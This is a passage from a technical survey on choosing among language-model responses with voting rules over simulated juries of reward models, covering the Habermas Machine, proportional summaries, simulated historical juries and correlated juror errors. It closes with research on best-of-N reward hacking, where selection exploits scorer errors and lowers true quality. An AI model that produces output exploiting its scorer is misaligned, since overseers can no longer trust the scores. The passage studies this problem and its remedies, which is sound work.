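| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0128 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0337 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0180 |
| GPT, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0101 |
| GPT, given the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0131 |
| GPT, given the statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0054 |
| GPT, given the voters' personas | 0.0030 | 0.0056 |

Plurality, which counts only first choices, did worse than picking a statement at random. The ranking of the rules was the same on data from real elections.

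Schulze's average critical epsilon of 0.0047 is small, though it is about ten times that of veto by consumption. With 100 voters and 100 statements, a critical epsilon can only be a multiple of 0.01, so more than half of Schulze's winners were exactly in the core. Veto by consumption was bound to do well on this measure because it is designed to find responses in the core. Its low scores show that a sample of 20 was enough on these data, but they don't show that people would prefer the statements it chose.

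GPT's compromises were about as good as Schulze's winners when its prompt included the voters' rankings or personas, but they were much worse when all the voters were conservative. For those voters, the compromise on abortion that GPT wrote from the topic alone had a mean critical epsilon of 0.28 (lower is better), compared with 0.18 for a random statement and 0.001 for veto by consumption. Adding the voters' personas only reduced this to 0.11. Models seem to write compromises that suit a fairly typical population, which is a reason to keep a vote even if they become good at writing compromises.

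### What a defender of majority rule can answer

Chooi and colleagues object to the Schulze rule, which the Habermas Machine uses, because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. The Habermas Machine's developers found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average across their experiments, but Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee for every group in every vote.

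A majoritarian would reply that choosing D in the college example disappoints six jurors to please four. The core would also let two jurors out of 30 rule out a response that the other 28 rank first, even if that response is the correct answer to the prompt.

More seriously, the veto depends on what else the model writes. With only C and D on the slate, the four jurors prefer 50% of it to C, too little to block C. The six can block D, so the core elects C, just as Schulze does. Adding E to the slate gives the minority its veto, even though everyone thinks E is worse than D. Schulze elects C in all these cases because it is immune to clones. Chooi and colleagues regard that immunity as a fault, as their example with one insult and 99 neutral summaries showed, but here it prevents the kinds of answer the model tends to write from determining who gets a veto.

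Their suggestion of writing each response from a random person's perspective would make the slate fairer, but it may not help the minority much. Suppose that 60% of people have one favourite, 40% have another, and both groups rank the same compromise second. A share $q$ of the responses express the compromise, and the rest express the favourite of whoever's perspective the model took. The minority then prefers a share $0.4(1-q) + q$ of the responses to the majority's favourite. It needs this share to be above 0.6 to block that favourite, so $q$ must be above one third. If $q$ is below one third, the majority can block the compromise, and its own favourite wins.

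Ballots also don't show how much the minority minds losing. Chooi and colleagues describe a method that accounts for this by making each response's probability proportional to the total utility it gives people. This makes it harder for groups to block responses that provide a lot of utility. If a clear majority ranks a response first and that response accounts for more than half of all utility, it is the only one in the core. But the method requires utilities that are comparable between people, which fitted jurors don't supply.

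I find the veto most convincing when a question has no correct answer and a bad response would seriously hurt the people who object to it. An operator can also use the veto first, to remove every response outside the core, and then hold an ordinary vote on those that remain. Chooi and colleagues suggest Borda for this vote.

### Choosing by lottery

All these methods return one response, so some group may lose every time the same question comes up. A lottery spreads the losses, most simply by picking a juror at random and returning its favourite response. In the college example, C would win 60% of the time and D 40%, in proportion to the size of each group. Near-duplicate responses would only divide a group's share among similar texts.

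However, picking a random juror's favourite answer never yields a compromise that no juror ranks first. In the 31-juror example, users would get A or B about equally often and never C, which every juror ranks second. One extreme juror among thirty would also determine about one answer in thirty.

A maximal lottery, which an earlier section introduced for its low distortion, works differently. No other lottery beats it on average in head-to-head votes. If $M$ is the table of margins, this means that the lottery $\pi$ satisfies

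$$\pi^\top M \pi' \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } \pi'$$

A computer can find the maximal lottery quickly by linear programming. In the 23-juror profile, where A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, the lottery returns B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend this rule because it follows majorities and randomises only when they conflict. They trained small Gemma 2 models on 2,048 simulated choices between colours. With the population from the earlier colour example, the model given standard training answered red almost every time, while the model trained with a method that approximates maximal lotteries answered blue, the majority's favourite. When the preferences formed a cycle, the model trained with that method gave each colour about a third of the time, while the model given standard training gave one arbitrary colour.

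But a maximal lottery gives all its probability to a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In the college example it always chooses C, so it doesn't help the four jurors.

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) propose a lottery that does protect minorities by maximising the Nash product of everyone's expected utility. They show that the result is in the "ex-ante core", meaning no group could do better for its members if it controlled a share of the probability equal to its share of the population. If six jurors value only C and four value only D, this lottery also picks C 60% of the time and D 40%. But if a compromise gives every juror at least 0.6 of the utility of their favourite, the lottery always picks the compromise. Its drawback is that it needs scores with a meaningful zero.

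Any lottery makes answers less consistent. With a 60-40 split, two people who ask the same question get different answers 48% of the time, and anyone who dislikes an answer can ask again until the other one comes up. The lottery is fair only across many answers, so a poorer student who asks once still has a 60% chance of not hearing about the grant. An operator could make the draw once per prompt and always return the same result, but then the losing side would never get its preferred answer to that prompt.

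### Putting several winners into one answer

In the college example, one answer can serve both groups by containing general advice and a passage on the grant. The aim is then to pick several responses that together represent the jurors' views in proportion. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, treat this as dividing a word limit among the jurors. If the answer may have 100 words, ten jurors control 10 words each, so the four jurors for the poorer students can together fill a passage of 40 words.

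The fairness condition assigns each person to one of the chosen statements, with the number of people per statement in proportion to its length. The condition is violated if a group is large enough, by the same proportion, for a statement that all its members rate at or above some level, while they all rate their assigned statements below that level. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would mislead readers about how common each opinion is. Under this condition, the first opinion gets 90% of the words.

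The algorithm starts at the highest rating and looks for the statement that the most people rate that highly. Longer statements need more supporters. If the statement has enough for its length, the algorithm adds it and sets aside the number of supporters required. When it finds no more statements with enough supporters, it lowers the required rating and repeats the search among the people who remain. Boehmer and colleagues proved that the result meets their condition if the language model predicts ratings and finds the best statements without error, and that the guarantee weakens gradually as errors grow.

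They used GPT-4o to build PROSE, a system based on this algorithm, and tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its output was limited to about 160 words. People's predicted ratings of their assigned statements averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.8 to 3.1 when the team gave GPT-4o everyone's text and asked for a proportional summary. PROSE also beat the three other methods they tried on all four datasets, though not always by a statistically significant margin. GPT-4o predicted the ratings too, using a different prompt, and nobody has checked them with the people who wrote the texts.

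Dividing an answer among groups of jurors makes it less clear. PROSE deliberately returns statements that may contradict one another, which suits a report on public opinion better than a request for advice. Someone who asks which necklace to buy may not want 60 words in favour of silver and 40 in favour of gold. If the jury for Freedman's question about women's rights included 16th-century traditionalists, they would get space for an argument against equality. If a language model merges the winning statements into smooth prose, no juror has ranked the resulting text. The operator would need to put that text to a second vote, since merging could weaken or drop the minority's passage.

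### Searching for a statement that the least satisfied person can accept

Instead of choosing among finished responses, Blair and Larson build a single statement piece by piece, with the least satisfied person in mind. They represent each person by a language model whose prompt contains that person's written opinion. A text suits the person if this model considers it probable. The score of a statement $X$ made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$ is

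$$\min_i \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi_i(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

where $\pi_i$ is person $i$'s model. This is the Rawlsian minimum applied to log-probabilities. The search can't try every possible text, so one version, beam search, keeps the four best partial statements after each token and extends only those. Another looks a few tokens ahead before it commits to the next one.

Blair and Larson tested both on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They scored each statement by its perplexity for the person it suited least. Lower perplexity is better, and a score of 1 would mean that the person's model predicted every token with certainty.

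| Method | Mean perplexity for the least satisfied person |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of 4 samples | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with Llama | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

The comparison favoured beam search, because beam search optimised almost the same quantity that the test measured and ordinary sampling got only four attempts. In a second experiment, with five questions and a different model, Blair and Larson increased the number of samples to 50 and returned the one with the best score for the least satisfied person. This simpler method beat beam search on all three measures, although narrowly on one. For one measure, GPT-4.1 ranked six methods' statements on behalf of each person, and each statement's score was the worst rank it received. The best of 50 samples averaged 3.3 and beam search averaged 5.1. For a jury,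 a larger slate therefore looks like a better use of computation than beam search, which takes about 120 passes through a model for every token with thirty jurors and four partial statements.

Probability is also a doubtful measure of support. Blair and Larson compared it with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion and found a positive but "somewhat low" correlation. A statement may be probable under every person's model because it is full of common phrases. Blair and Larson note that a search that looks only one token ahead may pick noncommittal, uninformative words, and they added the longer lookahead partly to prevent this. They have no fairness guarantee for single statements, and they recommend using the results as material for discussion rather than as binding decisions.

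## Experiments with human groups and with simulated juries

Tessler and colleagues ran the largest test of a jury of reward models on real people, with a total of 5,734 in the United Kingdom. Their system, the Habermas Machine, writes a statement that a small group might endorse on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

### How the Habermas Machine holds its votes

A group usually has five members, and each first spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. A 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, fine-tuned on statements that earlier groups had rated highly, then generates 16 candidate statements. A 1.4-billion-parameter version serves as the personalised reward model. It takes one person's opinion and one statement as input and predicts how much that person would agree with the statement. The same network is used for every juror $j$, with that juror's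 written opinion as $f_j$.

The team trained this reward model on rankings by real participants. They split each ranking into pairs, fitted a Bradley-Terry model, and added an objective that taught the network to recognise statements people considered well argued. When the machine runs, it picks a winner from the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, which the team chose because they wanted a rule that is immune to clones.

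The machine repeats this procedure four times, which requires 64 statements and, for five people, 320 predicted scores. The participants then rank the four winners themselves, and a second Schulze vote on these rankings selects the group's statement. Each member writes a critique of it. The machine uses the critiques to produce four revised statements, the group votes again, and everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised winner.

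In the three main groups, participants chose the revised statement between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have favoured it only because it came last, so the team ran a check with 245 other people. A machine wrote some of the revised statements using these people's critiques and others without them. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

### Human mediators and changes of mind

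To compare the machine with people, the team recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random as mediator. The mediators received some training and could earn a large bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the team adjusted for length. The mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would do against professionals.

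The team measured division by asking people before and after the discussion whether they agreed with a position, for example that taxes are too high. A group's agreement score is the gap between the percentages on the two sides, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one of the three main sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement scores did not change.

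The side that began as the majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the side that began as the minority gained them in 20% to 26%. The statements still reflected minority opinions. The team estimated how much weight each side had in the statements by comparing embeddings of the statements and the opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. An online citizens' assembly of a further 200 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population, had similar results.

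Reading a good summary of everybody's views may be enough to bring a group's opinions closer together, whether a person or the machine writes it. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged about as much in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won as in those where the machine's did.

### How well the jurors predicted people's rankings

The simulated vote is only useful if the reward model can predict how people would rank the statements. Tessler and colleagues compared theirs with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger Google model, which they prompted with the question and a person's opinion and asked to rank statements on that person's behalf. Gemini did better than chance, but the small fine-tuned model predicted the rankings significantly better for both individuals and groups, probably because it had been trained on thousands of rankings of this kind of text. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now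 two generations old, and a current model might do as well as the fine-tuned one with a prompt alone. The comparison still suggests that an operator who has ranking data should use it to train the simulated jurors.

The team also tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed more than fine-tuning the model that wrote the statements. This is good evidence for choosing among samples with personalised reward models.

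This result is not evidence for the Schulze method, because the team removed the reward model and the vote together and never replaced Schulze with another rule, either in the simulated election or in the vote among participants. Adding up the predicted scores might have worked just as well, since three ways of combining scores gave no reliable difference in the earlier experiment by Bakker and colleagues. The slates also left little room for different rules to pick different winners. All 16 statements came from a model trained to write consensus statements, and 96% of the group statements fell between the group's own opinions on the scale from agreement to disagreement.

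The team published the participants' rankings, so anyone can recount the human votes under other rules. A recount would show how often the rules produce different winners when five people rank four statements. But all four statements had already won a Schulze vote, so it can't show which of the original 16 would have won under another rule.

### Freedman's simulated juries

Freedman did vary the voting rule, using simulated people. She asked her juries whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men, whether marriage should be defined as a lifelong union of a man and a woman with the husband as head of the household, and whether the state should try and punish people accused of witchcraft. Claude Opus 5 wrote ten responses to each question, following a list of moral profiles. Some profiles appeared two or three times on a list, so every set of ten included near-duplicates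 that took the same position in different words.

The jurors scored the responses on six moral dimensions, as in the earlier example. Each jury had 30 members, either all from one century (the 16th, 20th or 21st) or ten from each. Each century has two camps. Traditionalists outnumber reformists in the 16th, and progressives outnumber conservatives in the 21st. The 20th has liberals and traditionalists, with neither labelled as the majority. She drew each kind of jury 200 times, with new simulated people each time, and counted the ballots under plurality, Borda, instant runoff and Copeland.

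The table gives the response that won most often and the share of the 200 draws it won. The letters W, M and T stand for the questions on women's rights, marriage and witch trials, so W6 is the sixth response on women's rights. The correlation column gives the average similarity of two jurors' ballots, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and -1 means opposite orders.

| Question | Jury | Correlation | Plurality | Borda | Instant runoff | Copeland |
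|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's rights | 16th century | 0.74 | W6 (100%) | W6 (100%) | W6 (100%) | W6 (100%) |
| | 20th century | 0.08 | W8 (67%) | W8 (97%) | W8 (81%) | W8 (94%) |
| | 21st century | 0.50 | W3 (100%) | W3 (55%) | W3 (95%) | W3 (93%) |
| | Mixed | 0.04 | W6 (55%) | W8 (66%) | W6 (67%) | W8 (66%) |
| Marriage | 16th century | 0.73 | M4 (98%) | M4 (95%) | M4 (98%) | M4 (95%) |
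| | 20th century | 0.09 | M6 (64%) | M6 (85%) | M6 (81%) | M6 (84%) |
| | 21st century | 0.49 | M9 (89%) | M1 (94%) | M9 (64%) | M9 (51%) |
| | Mixed | 0.01 | M4 (47%) | M6 (70%) | M4 (41%) | M6 (80%) |
| Witch trials | 16th century | 0.85 | T3 (91%) | T3 (99%) | T3 (98%) | T3 (98%) |
| | 20th century | 0.08 | T3 (57%) | T3 (79%) | T3 (71%) | T3 (57%) |
| | 21st century | 0.40 | T9 (97%) | T4 (98%) | T9 (81%) | T4 (59%) |
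| | Mixed | 0.06 | T3 (63%) | T3 (93%) | T3 (88%) | T3 (81%) |

All four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of the nine cases with a single century, but in only one of the three mixed cases.

The winner depended more on who sat on the jury than on how the votes were counted. It differed in 32 of 36 comparisons between two centuries under the same rule, and in 15 of 72 comparisons between two rules with the same jury. The first figure is high partly because Freedman wrote the value profiles to make the centuries disagree.

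### Why the mixed juries split

On women's rights, the mixed juries chose W6 under plurality and instant runoff, but W8 under Borda and Copeland. On marriage, they chose M4 under the first two rules and M6 under the other two. The responses' ratings explain the difference. W6 rejects equal rights, and M4 argues that a husband governs his household as a king governs the realm. Both have the lowest possible rating on equality, which appeals to traditionalists and repels progressives. W8 supports the vote for women in return for their wartime work and has no negative ratings. M6 gives the husband the final word because he provides for the family, but adds that he should listen first. Its only negative rating is a mild one on equality.

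The table below applies the average weights of a 16th-century traditionalist and a 21st-century progressive to these responses.

| Response | Elected by the mixed jury under | Traditionalist's score | Progressive's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W6 | Plurality, instant runoff | 7.2 (1st) | -3.6 (tied for last) |
| W8 | Borda, Copeland | 3.1 (6th) | 2.4 (tied for 4th) |
| M4 | Plurality, instant runoff | 6.8 (1st) | -4.4 (last) |
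| M6 | Borda, Copeland | 5.1 (5th) | 0.0 (6th) |
| T3 | All four rules | 6.3 (1st) | -0.4 (8th) |

Traditionalists rank W6 and M4 first. Few jurors outside the 20th century rank W8 and M6 first, but progressives place them far above W6 and M4, and the 20th-century juries elect them outright. Progressives and 20th-century jurors together usually outnumber the traditionalists in a head-to-head vote, so Copeland gives the same result as Borda.

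Instant runoff often eliminates the compromise before it can benefit from this support. It elected W6, the response that denies women equal rights, in 67% of draws, while Copeland elected W8 in 66%. If both rules counted the same 200 juries, instant runoff must have elected W6 in at least 33% of draws even though W8 had the best head-to-head record. The earlier example based on the Burlington election showed the same weakness.

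The voting rules agreed on the witch-trials question, which is better explained by the ratings of one response, T3, than by Freedman's suggestion that the mixed jurors' rankings may have been unusually uniform. T3, which calls on magistrates to punish witches, is the traditionalists' favourite and has no negative ratings. The 16th- and 20th-century juries both elect it when they vote alone, so there is no separate compromise for Borda and Copeland to select. The mixed jurors' rankings had an average correlation of 0.06 on this question, hardly different from 0.04 and 0.01 on the other two.

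### Whether a divided jury makes the rule matter more

Freedman cautiously concludes that the voting rule may matter more when the jurors come from diverse populations. The count of seven in nine against one in three supports this only weakly, because if the four disputed cases had been distributed at random among the twelve, at least two would have fallen on the mixed juries 24% of the time.

The correlations are more direct evidence against her reading. The 20th-century juries had average correlations of 0.08 to 0.09, so their members disagreed almost as much as those of the mixed juries, yet all four rules gave the same most frequent winner on every question. The 21st-century juries were much more united, with averages of 0.40 to 0.50, but the most frequent winner depended on the rule for two questions out of three. Only the 16th-century juries fit the expected pattern, with high correlations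 and the same most frequent winner under every rule.

Average correlation is a poor guide to whether voting rules will agree, because it covers the whole ballot, including the order of responses that have no chance of winning. Suppose that 30 jurors all rank the same response first, but 15 rank the other nine in one order and 15 in the reverse order. The average correlation is only 0.25, yet every rule elects the shared favourite. If instead 18 jurors rank their top three responses A, B, B′ and the other 12 rank them B, B′, A, while all 30 agree on the remaining seven, the average correlation is 0.98. A has a majority of first places and wins under plurality, instant runoff and Copeland, but Borda elects B by 252 points to 246.

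The choice of voting rule matters when the response with the most first places is not the one with the broadest support. In the 20th-century juries, the compromise responses, W8 and M6, were also the most common favourites, so they won even under plurality. Both have the top rating for proportionality, which both camps of that century may value. To find out whether the choice of rule matters for a prompt, an operator would learn more by running several rules on the ballots than by measuring how much the jurors disagree.

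### Near-duplicates that helped Borda

Both splits in the 21st century also involve the near-duplicates. On marriage, Borda elected M1, which describes marriage as a partnership between two equal adults. M2 takes the same position in different words, and its six ratings are identical to M1's, so every juror gives the two the same score. If the software had broken these ties at random, M1 and M2 would have won about equally often. But M1 won 94% of the draws, so the software must have placed M1 directly above M2 on nearly every ballot.

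Under Borda, a response gains from having a slightly weaker copy, as an earlier section showed, and that happens here. An average progressive scores M9 at 4.7 and both M1 and M2 at 4.6. Individual progressives vary around that average, and the spread Freedman gave them implies that about 59% prefer M9 and 41% prefer M1, before any errors in fitting. Out of 100 progressives, the 59 who rank the responses M9, M1, M2 each give M9 one point more than M1. The 41 who rank them M1, M2, M9 each give M1 two points more than M9, because M2 ranks between them. M1 therefore leads by 82 points to 59, although most progressives prefer M9. Without M2, M9 would lead by 59 to 41.

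The conservative minority probably leans towards M1, since M9 has a negative rating on loyalty and M1 does not. That would explain why the full jury is almost evenly divided, with M9 winning under Copeland in only 51% of draws. With an evenly divided jury of thirty, the copy, M2, gives M1 about 15 extra points. Without M2, the Borda contest would probably be close.

The witch trials follow the same pattern. An average progressive scores T9 at 5.6 and both T4 and its copy, T5, at 5.2. Borda elected T4 in 98% of draws. The copy may not fully explain this result. T9 goes against authority and purity as strongly as the scale allows, so conservatives are likely to rank it very low, which would help T4 under Borda even without the copy.

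The experiment made plurality look better than it should. If every ballot ranks M1 above M2, M2 never takes a first place from M1, and the vote can't split between them. The same is true of most of the other planted duplicates. W4, W5 and W6 come from a single profile, but W6 was rated higher on loyalty and the same on everything else, so every juror who values loyalty ranks it above the other two. T3 likewise equals or exceeds T1 and T2 on every dimension. People who read the actual texts would disagree about which wording is best, which would make plurality perform worse and remove most of Borda's bonus.

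The splits also differ in how much they would matter to a user. M1 and M9 both reject the traditional definition of marriage, and T4 and T9 both oppose witch trials, so changing the rule in those cases changes only the argument. In the mixed juries on women's rights, it changes the answer from no to a qualified yes.

### How stable the winners were

A table of most frequent winners leaves out much of the variation between draws. For the 21st-century juries on women's rights, W3 was the most frequent winner under both rules, but plurality elected it in every draw and Borda in only 55%, so the rules disagreed in 45% of draws. On marriage, where the most frequent winners differed, plurality elected M9 in 89% of draws and Borda elected M1 in 94%, so both results occurred together in at least 83% of draws. The next table gives the smallest share of draws in which plurality and Borda must have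 elected different responses, assuming that both counted the same juries.

| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's rights | 0% | 30% | 45% | 21% |
| Marriage | 3% | 21% | 83% | 17% |
| Witch trials | 8% | 22% | 95% | 30% |

These figures are minimums, and the true ones for the mixed juries could be much higher. But the published results guarantee frequent disagreement only for the 21st-century juries. The 20th-century juries look unanimous in the table of winners, yet the two rules produced different winners in at least a fifth of draws on every question.

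Some winners also had little support across the juries that Freedman drew. Under instant runoff, M4 was the mixed jury's most frequent choice on marriage, but it won in only 41% of the 200 draws. The margin of error on that share is about seven points.

Ties add to the uncertainty. When instant runoff or Copeland returned several winners, Freedman took the one with the lowest number, which favours M4 over M6 and W6 over W8. A jury of thirty can also split 15 to 15. If it splits this way between T4 and T9, T4 still wins under Copeland because it has one more victory, over its own copy. If the jurors were about evenly divided, such ties would account for about 14 of the 59 percentage points in T4's share of wins. T4 would then have beaten T9 outright in about 45% of draws, and T9 would have won at most 41%.

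### What the simulated values can support

Freedman based her average weights for each century on a broad assumption that loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality once counted for more and equality for less, not on estimates from historical data. She points out that the winner in a uniform population therefore depends largely on how she constructed that population. The profiles are rough enough that the 20th-century juries most often voted for the state to punish witches, whichever voting rule was used.

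The ratings have a similar weakness. Two copies of Claude Opus 5 rated the responses without seeing the target profiles, and gave identical ratings 93% of the time. But the same model had written the responses, so the agreement doesn't show that people would read them in the same way. The ratings also reduce each response to six numbers, so a juror can't prefer one because it is clearer or better argued, though real people often would.

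The experiment shows that common voting rules can pick different winners from the ballots of fitted reward models, and that a compromise answer can win under Borda and Copeland but lose under plurality and instant runoff. It can't show how often this would happen with real jurors and with slates of answers not designed to cover opposing moral positions. It also leaves out Schulze, ranked pairs and minimax, which could pick a different winner from Copeland when a jury has no Condorcet winner.

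### Later systems and studies

Most later work has kept the voting rule fixed. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform on which an AI agent represents each user and ranks the candidate statements, and the Schulze method then combines the rankings. In the Habermas Machine, one central model writes every candidate. Habermolt's main change is to let any agent add a statement to cover an important position it identifies as missing. Users can edit or withdraw what their agent has submitted, and the system then recounts the votes. This gives users some control over which responses are put to the vote, which matters under any voting rule.

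*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* did vary the voting rule in its test on political statements, described in the previous section, but its voters were also simulated. Neither that study nor Freedman's had people compare the answers that different rules chose.

Blair and Larson tested whether the Habermas Machine's procedure works better with more candidate statements. They used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to write the statements, and again measured perplexity for the least satisfied person, where lower is better. With one candidate, and therefore no real vote, the average was 15.5. With 50 candidates it was 15.6, and with numbers in between it ranged from 17.1 to 19.6. Scores from a second model, used as a judge, also showed no clear improvement.

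Returning the candidate with the best score for the least satisfied person did better at every size, but the test favours that method, as it favoured beam search in the previous section. It was ahead even with a single candidate, when neither method has a choice to make, so part of the gap must come from how the two procedures write their statements. The flat scores for the Habermas procedure are more informative. Its Schulze vote follows majorities, and adding more statements did not lead it to choose ones that suited the least satisfied person better.

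## Juror errors, reward hacking and manipulation

Two jurors can disagree because the people they represent want different things, or because at least one juror mispredicts what its person wants. A vote should reflect the first kind of disagreement and cancel out the second, but both look the same on a ballot.

### When errors cancel

Suppose three people all prefer response a to response b, and each person's juror has a 70% chance of ranking the two correctly. The majority is right if all three jurors are right or if exactly two are. If their errors are independent, the probability is

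$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such jurors, it would be right about 90% of the time. This illustrates the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If the jurors always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many jurors there are.

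Errors cancel less well when people's preferences differ. If two of the three people prefer answer a and the third prefers answer b, jurors with the same 70% accuracy elect answer a only 61.6% of the time. When the third juror votes correctly, its vote counts against a, so a mistake by either of the other two changes the result.

Fitted jurors can therefore easily get a close vote wrong. Freedman's jurors ordered between 86% and 91% of response pairs as their simulated people would. Suppose that each of thirty jurors independently has a 10% chance of misordering a given pair:

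| True preferences | Jury agrees | Jury ties | Jury reverses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 12 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| 16 to 14 | 58% | 22% | 21% |

The real risk in a close vote may be higher, because a juror is most likely to misorder responses that the person it models likes almost equally. Freedman counted the ballots of the fitted jurors, so the variation between her 200 draws reflects both the choice of simulated people and the errors in fitting them. She could separate the two by recounting the same juries with their true weights, which the simulation provides.

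Independent errors can also favour one side if the other side's jurors are less accurate. Suppose 18 of 30 people prefer response a, but their jurors misorder the pair 25% of the time, while the other 12 people's jurors do so 5% of the time. Response a then gets 14.1 of the 30 votes on average and loses more often than it wins. This could happen to any group whose tastes the shared basis functions describe poorly.

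### Why jurors on one network share mistakes

Low-rank jurors differ only in their weights, since all of them use the same basis values for a response. If the shared network gets those values wrong by $\delta(y)$, the error in juror $j$'s score is

$$w_j^\top \delta(y)$$

in addition to any error in the weights themselves. Two jurors whose weights on the misread dimension have the same sign will err in the same direction, even if one weight is much larger than the other.

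A mix of values protects a jury against raters' errors on questions that divide it, but gives little protection on qualities that everyone wants, such as accuracy. Care is one of Freedman's six moral dimensions, and its average weight is positive in all six of her camps, from 0.5 for 16th-century traditionalists to 1.2 for 21st-century progressives. If the raters overestimated how caring a response was, the response would rise or keep its place on the ballot of a typical juror from every camp. An overestimate on equality would lower the response's score with the traditionalists and raise it with the progressives, so the two effects would partly cancel in the vote.

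Freedman's accuracy figures don't include errors in the shared network, because she used the same ratings to define the simulated people's true preferences and to fit the jurors. With real people, these errors would add to the ones she measured.

### Evidence from panels of language models

The best recent measurements of shared errors come from language models that act as judges. These judges all try to give the same correct answer, whereas each juror predicts a different person, so the comparison is indirect. Researchers summarise the overlap in a panel's errors by an effective number of independent judges:

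$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If $\bar{\rho}$ is 0, all $n$ judges count, and if it is 1, the panel is worth one judge.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better.

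| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas the expected number with independent errors is less than one. Established methods of giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. Switching from Borda to Schulze is unlikely to remove shared errors either.

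More accurate judges were no more independent in their mistakes. The three frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Jurors built on one network are probably more like copies of one model than like a mixed panel. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between the errors of two judges that differed only in their random training seed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that adding copies of a small Qwen3 model to a jury raised accuracy only from 46.3% with one copy to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If the errors of thirty jurors were correlated at 0.37, the effective number of jurors would be about 2.6, and adding more could not raise it above 2.7. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number measures how much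 the votes vary by chance and does not predict how often the majority is right.

One filter proposed for panels of judges gives less weight to a verdict when the judges behind it tend to make the same errors. Using it on a jury would be risky, because twenty jurors may vote alike either because they share a fault or because they represent twenty people with similar values. In the second case, the filter would reduce those people's influence on the result. To tell the two cases apart, an operator needs to know what the people themselves prefer, for example from comparisons that many of them answered and that were not used to fit the jurors.

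### How best-of-N finds a scorer's mistakes

So far the responses have been fixed, but the language model can also write responses that happen to exploit a juror's errors. Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to this. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value.

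Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. The best of 16 scores will then exceed the average by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of quality. On average, half of this lead is error and half is higher quality, so drawing more responses still improves the chosen response, but only by half as much as its score rises.

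Reward hacking is worse than this, because the selected response has a higher score but lower quality. It can happen when the scorer greatly overrates rare responses. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are poor but contain something that earns the top score. The chance that a slate includes at least one of them is 15% for a slate of 16, 63% for a slate of 100, and 99% for a slate of 512. The quality of the selected response therefore improves at first as the slate grows, then falls sharply.

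Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the expected true quality under best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or reverses direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold. Their theorem also allows for steady improvement, so it doesn't show that every reward model has a hacking threshold. It covers selection by a single score, and a ranked vote need not follow the same pattern.

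In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the fall in accuracy on reasoning problems with known answers. They drew up to 512 responses from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, and used an older reward model to select one. They also tested a remedy they call caution, which trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A large prediction error suggests that a response is unusual and its score unreliable, so the method subtracts a penalty from the score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best slate size and at 512 responses.

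| Selection by | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BBH-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
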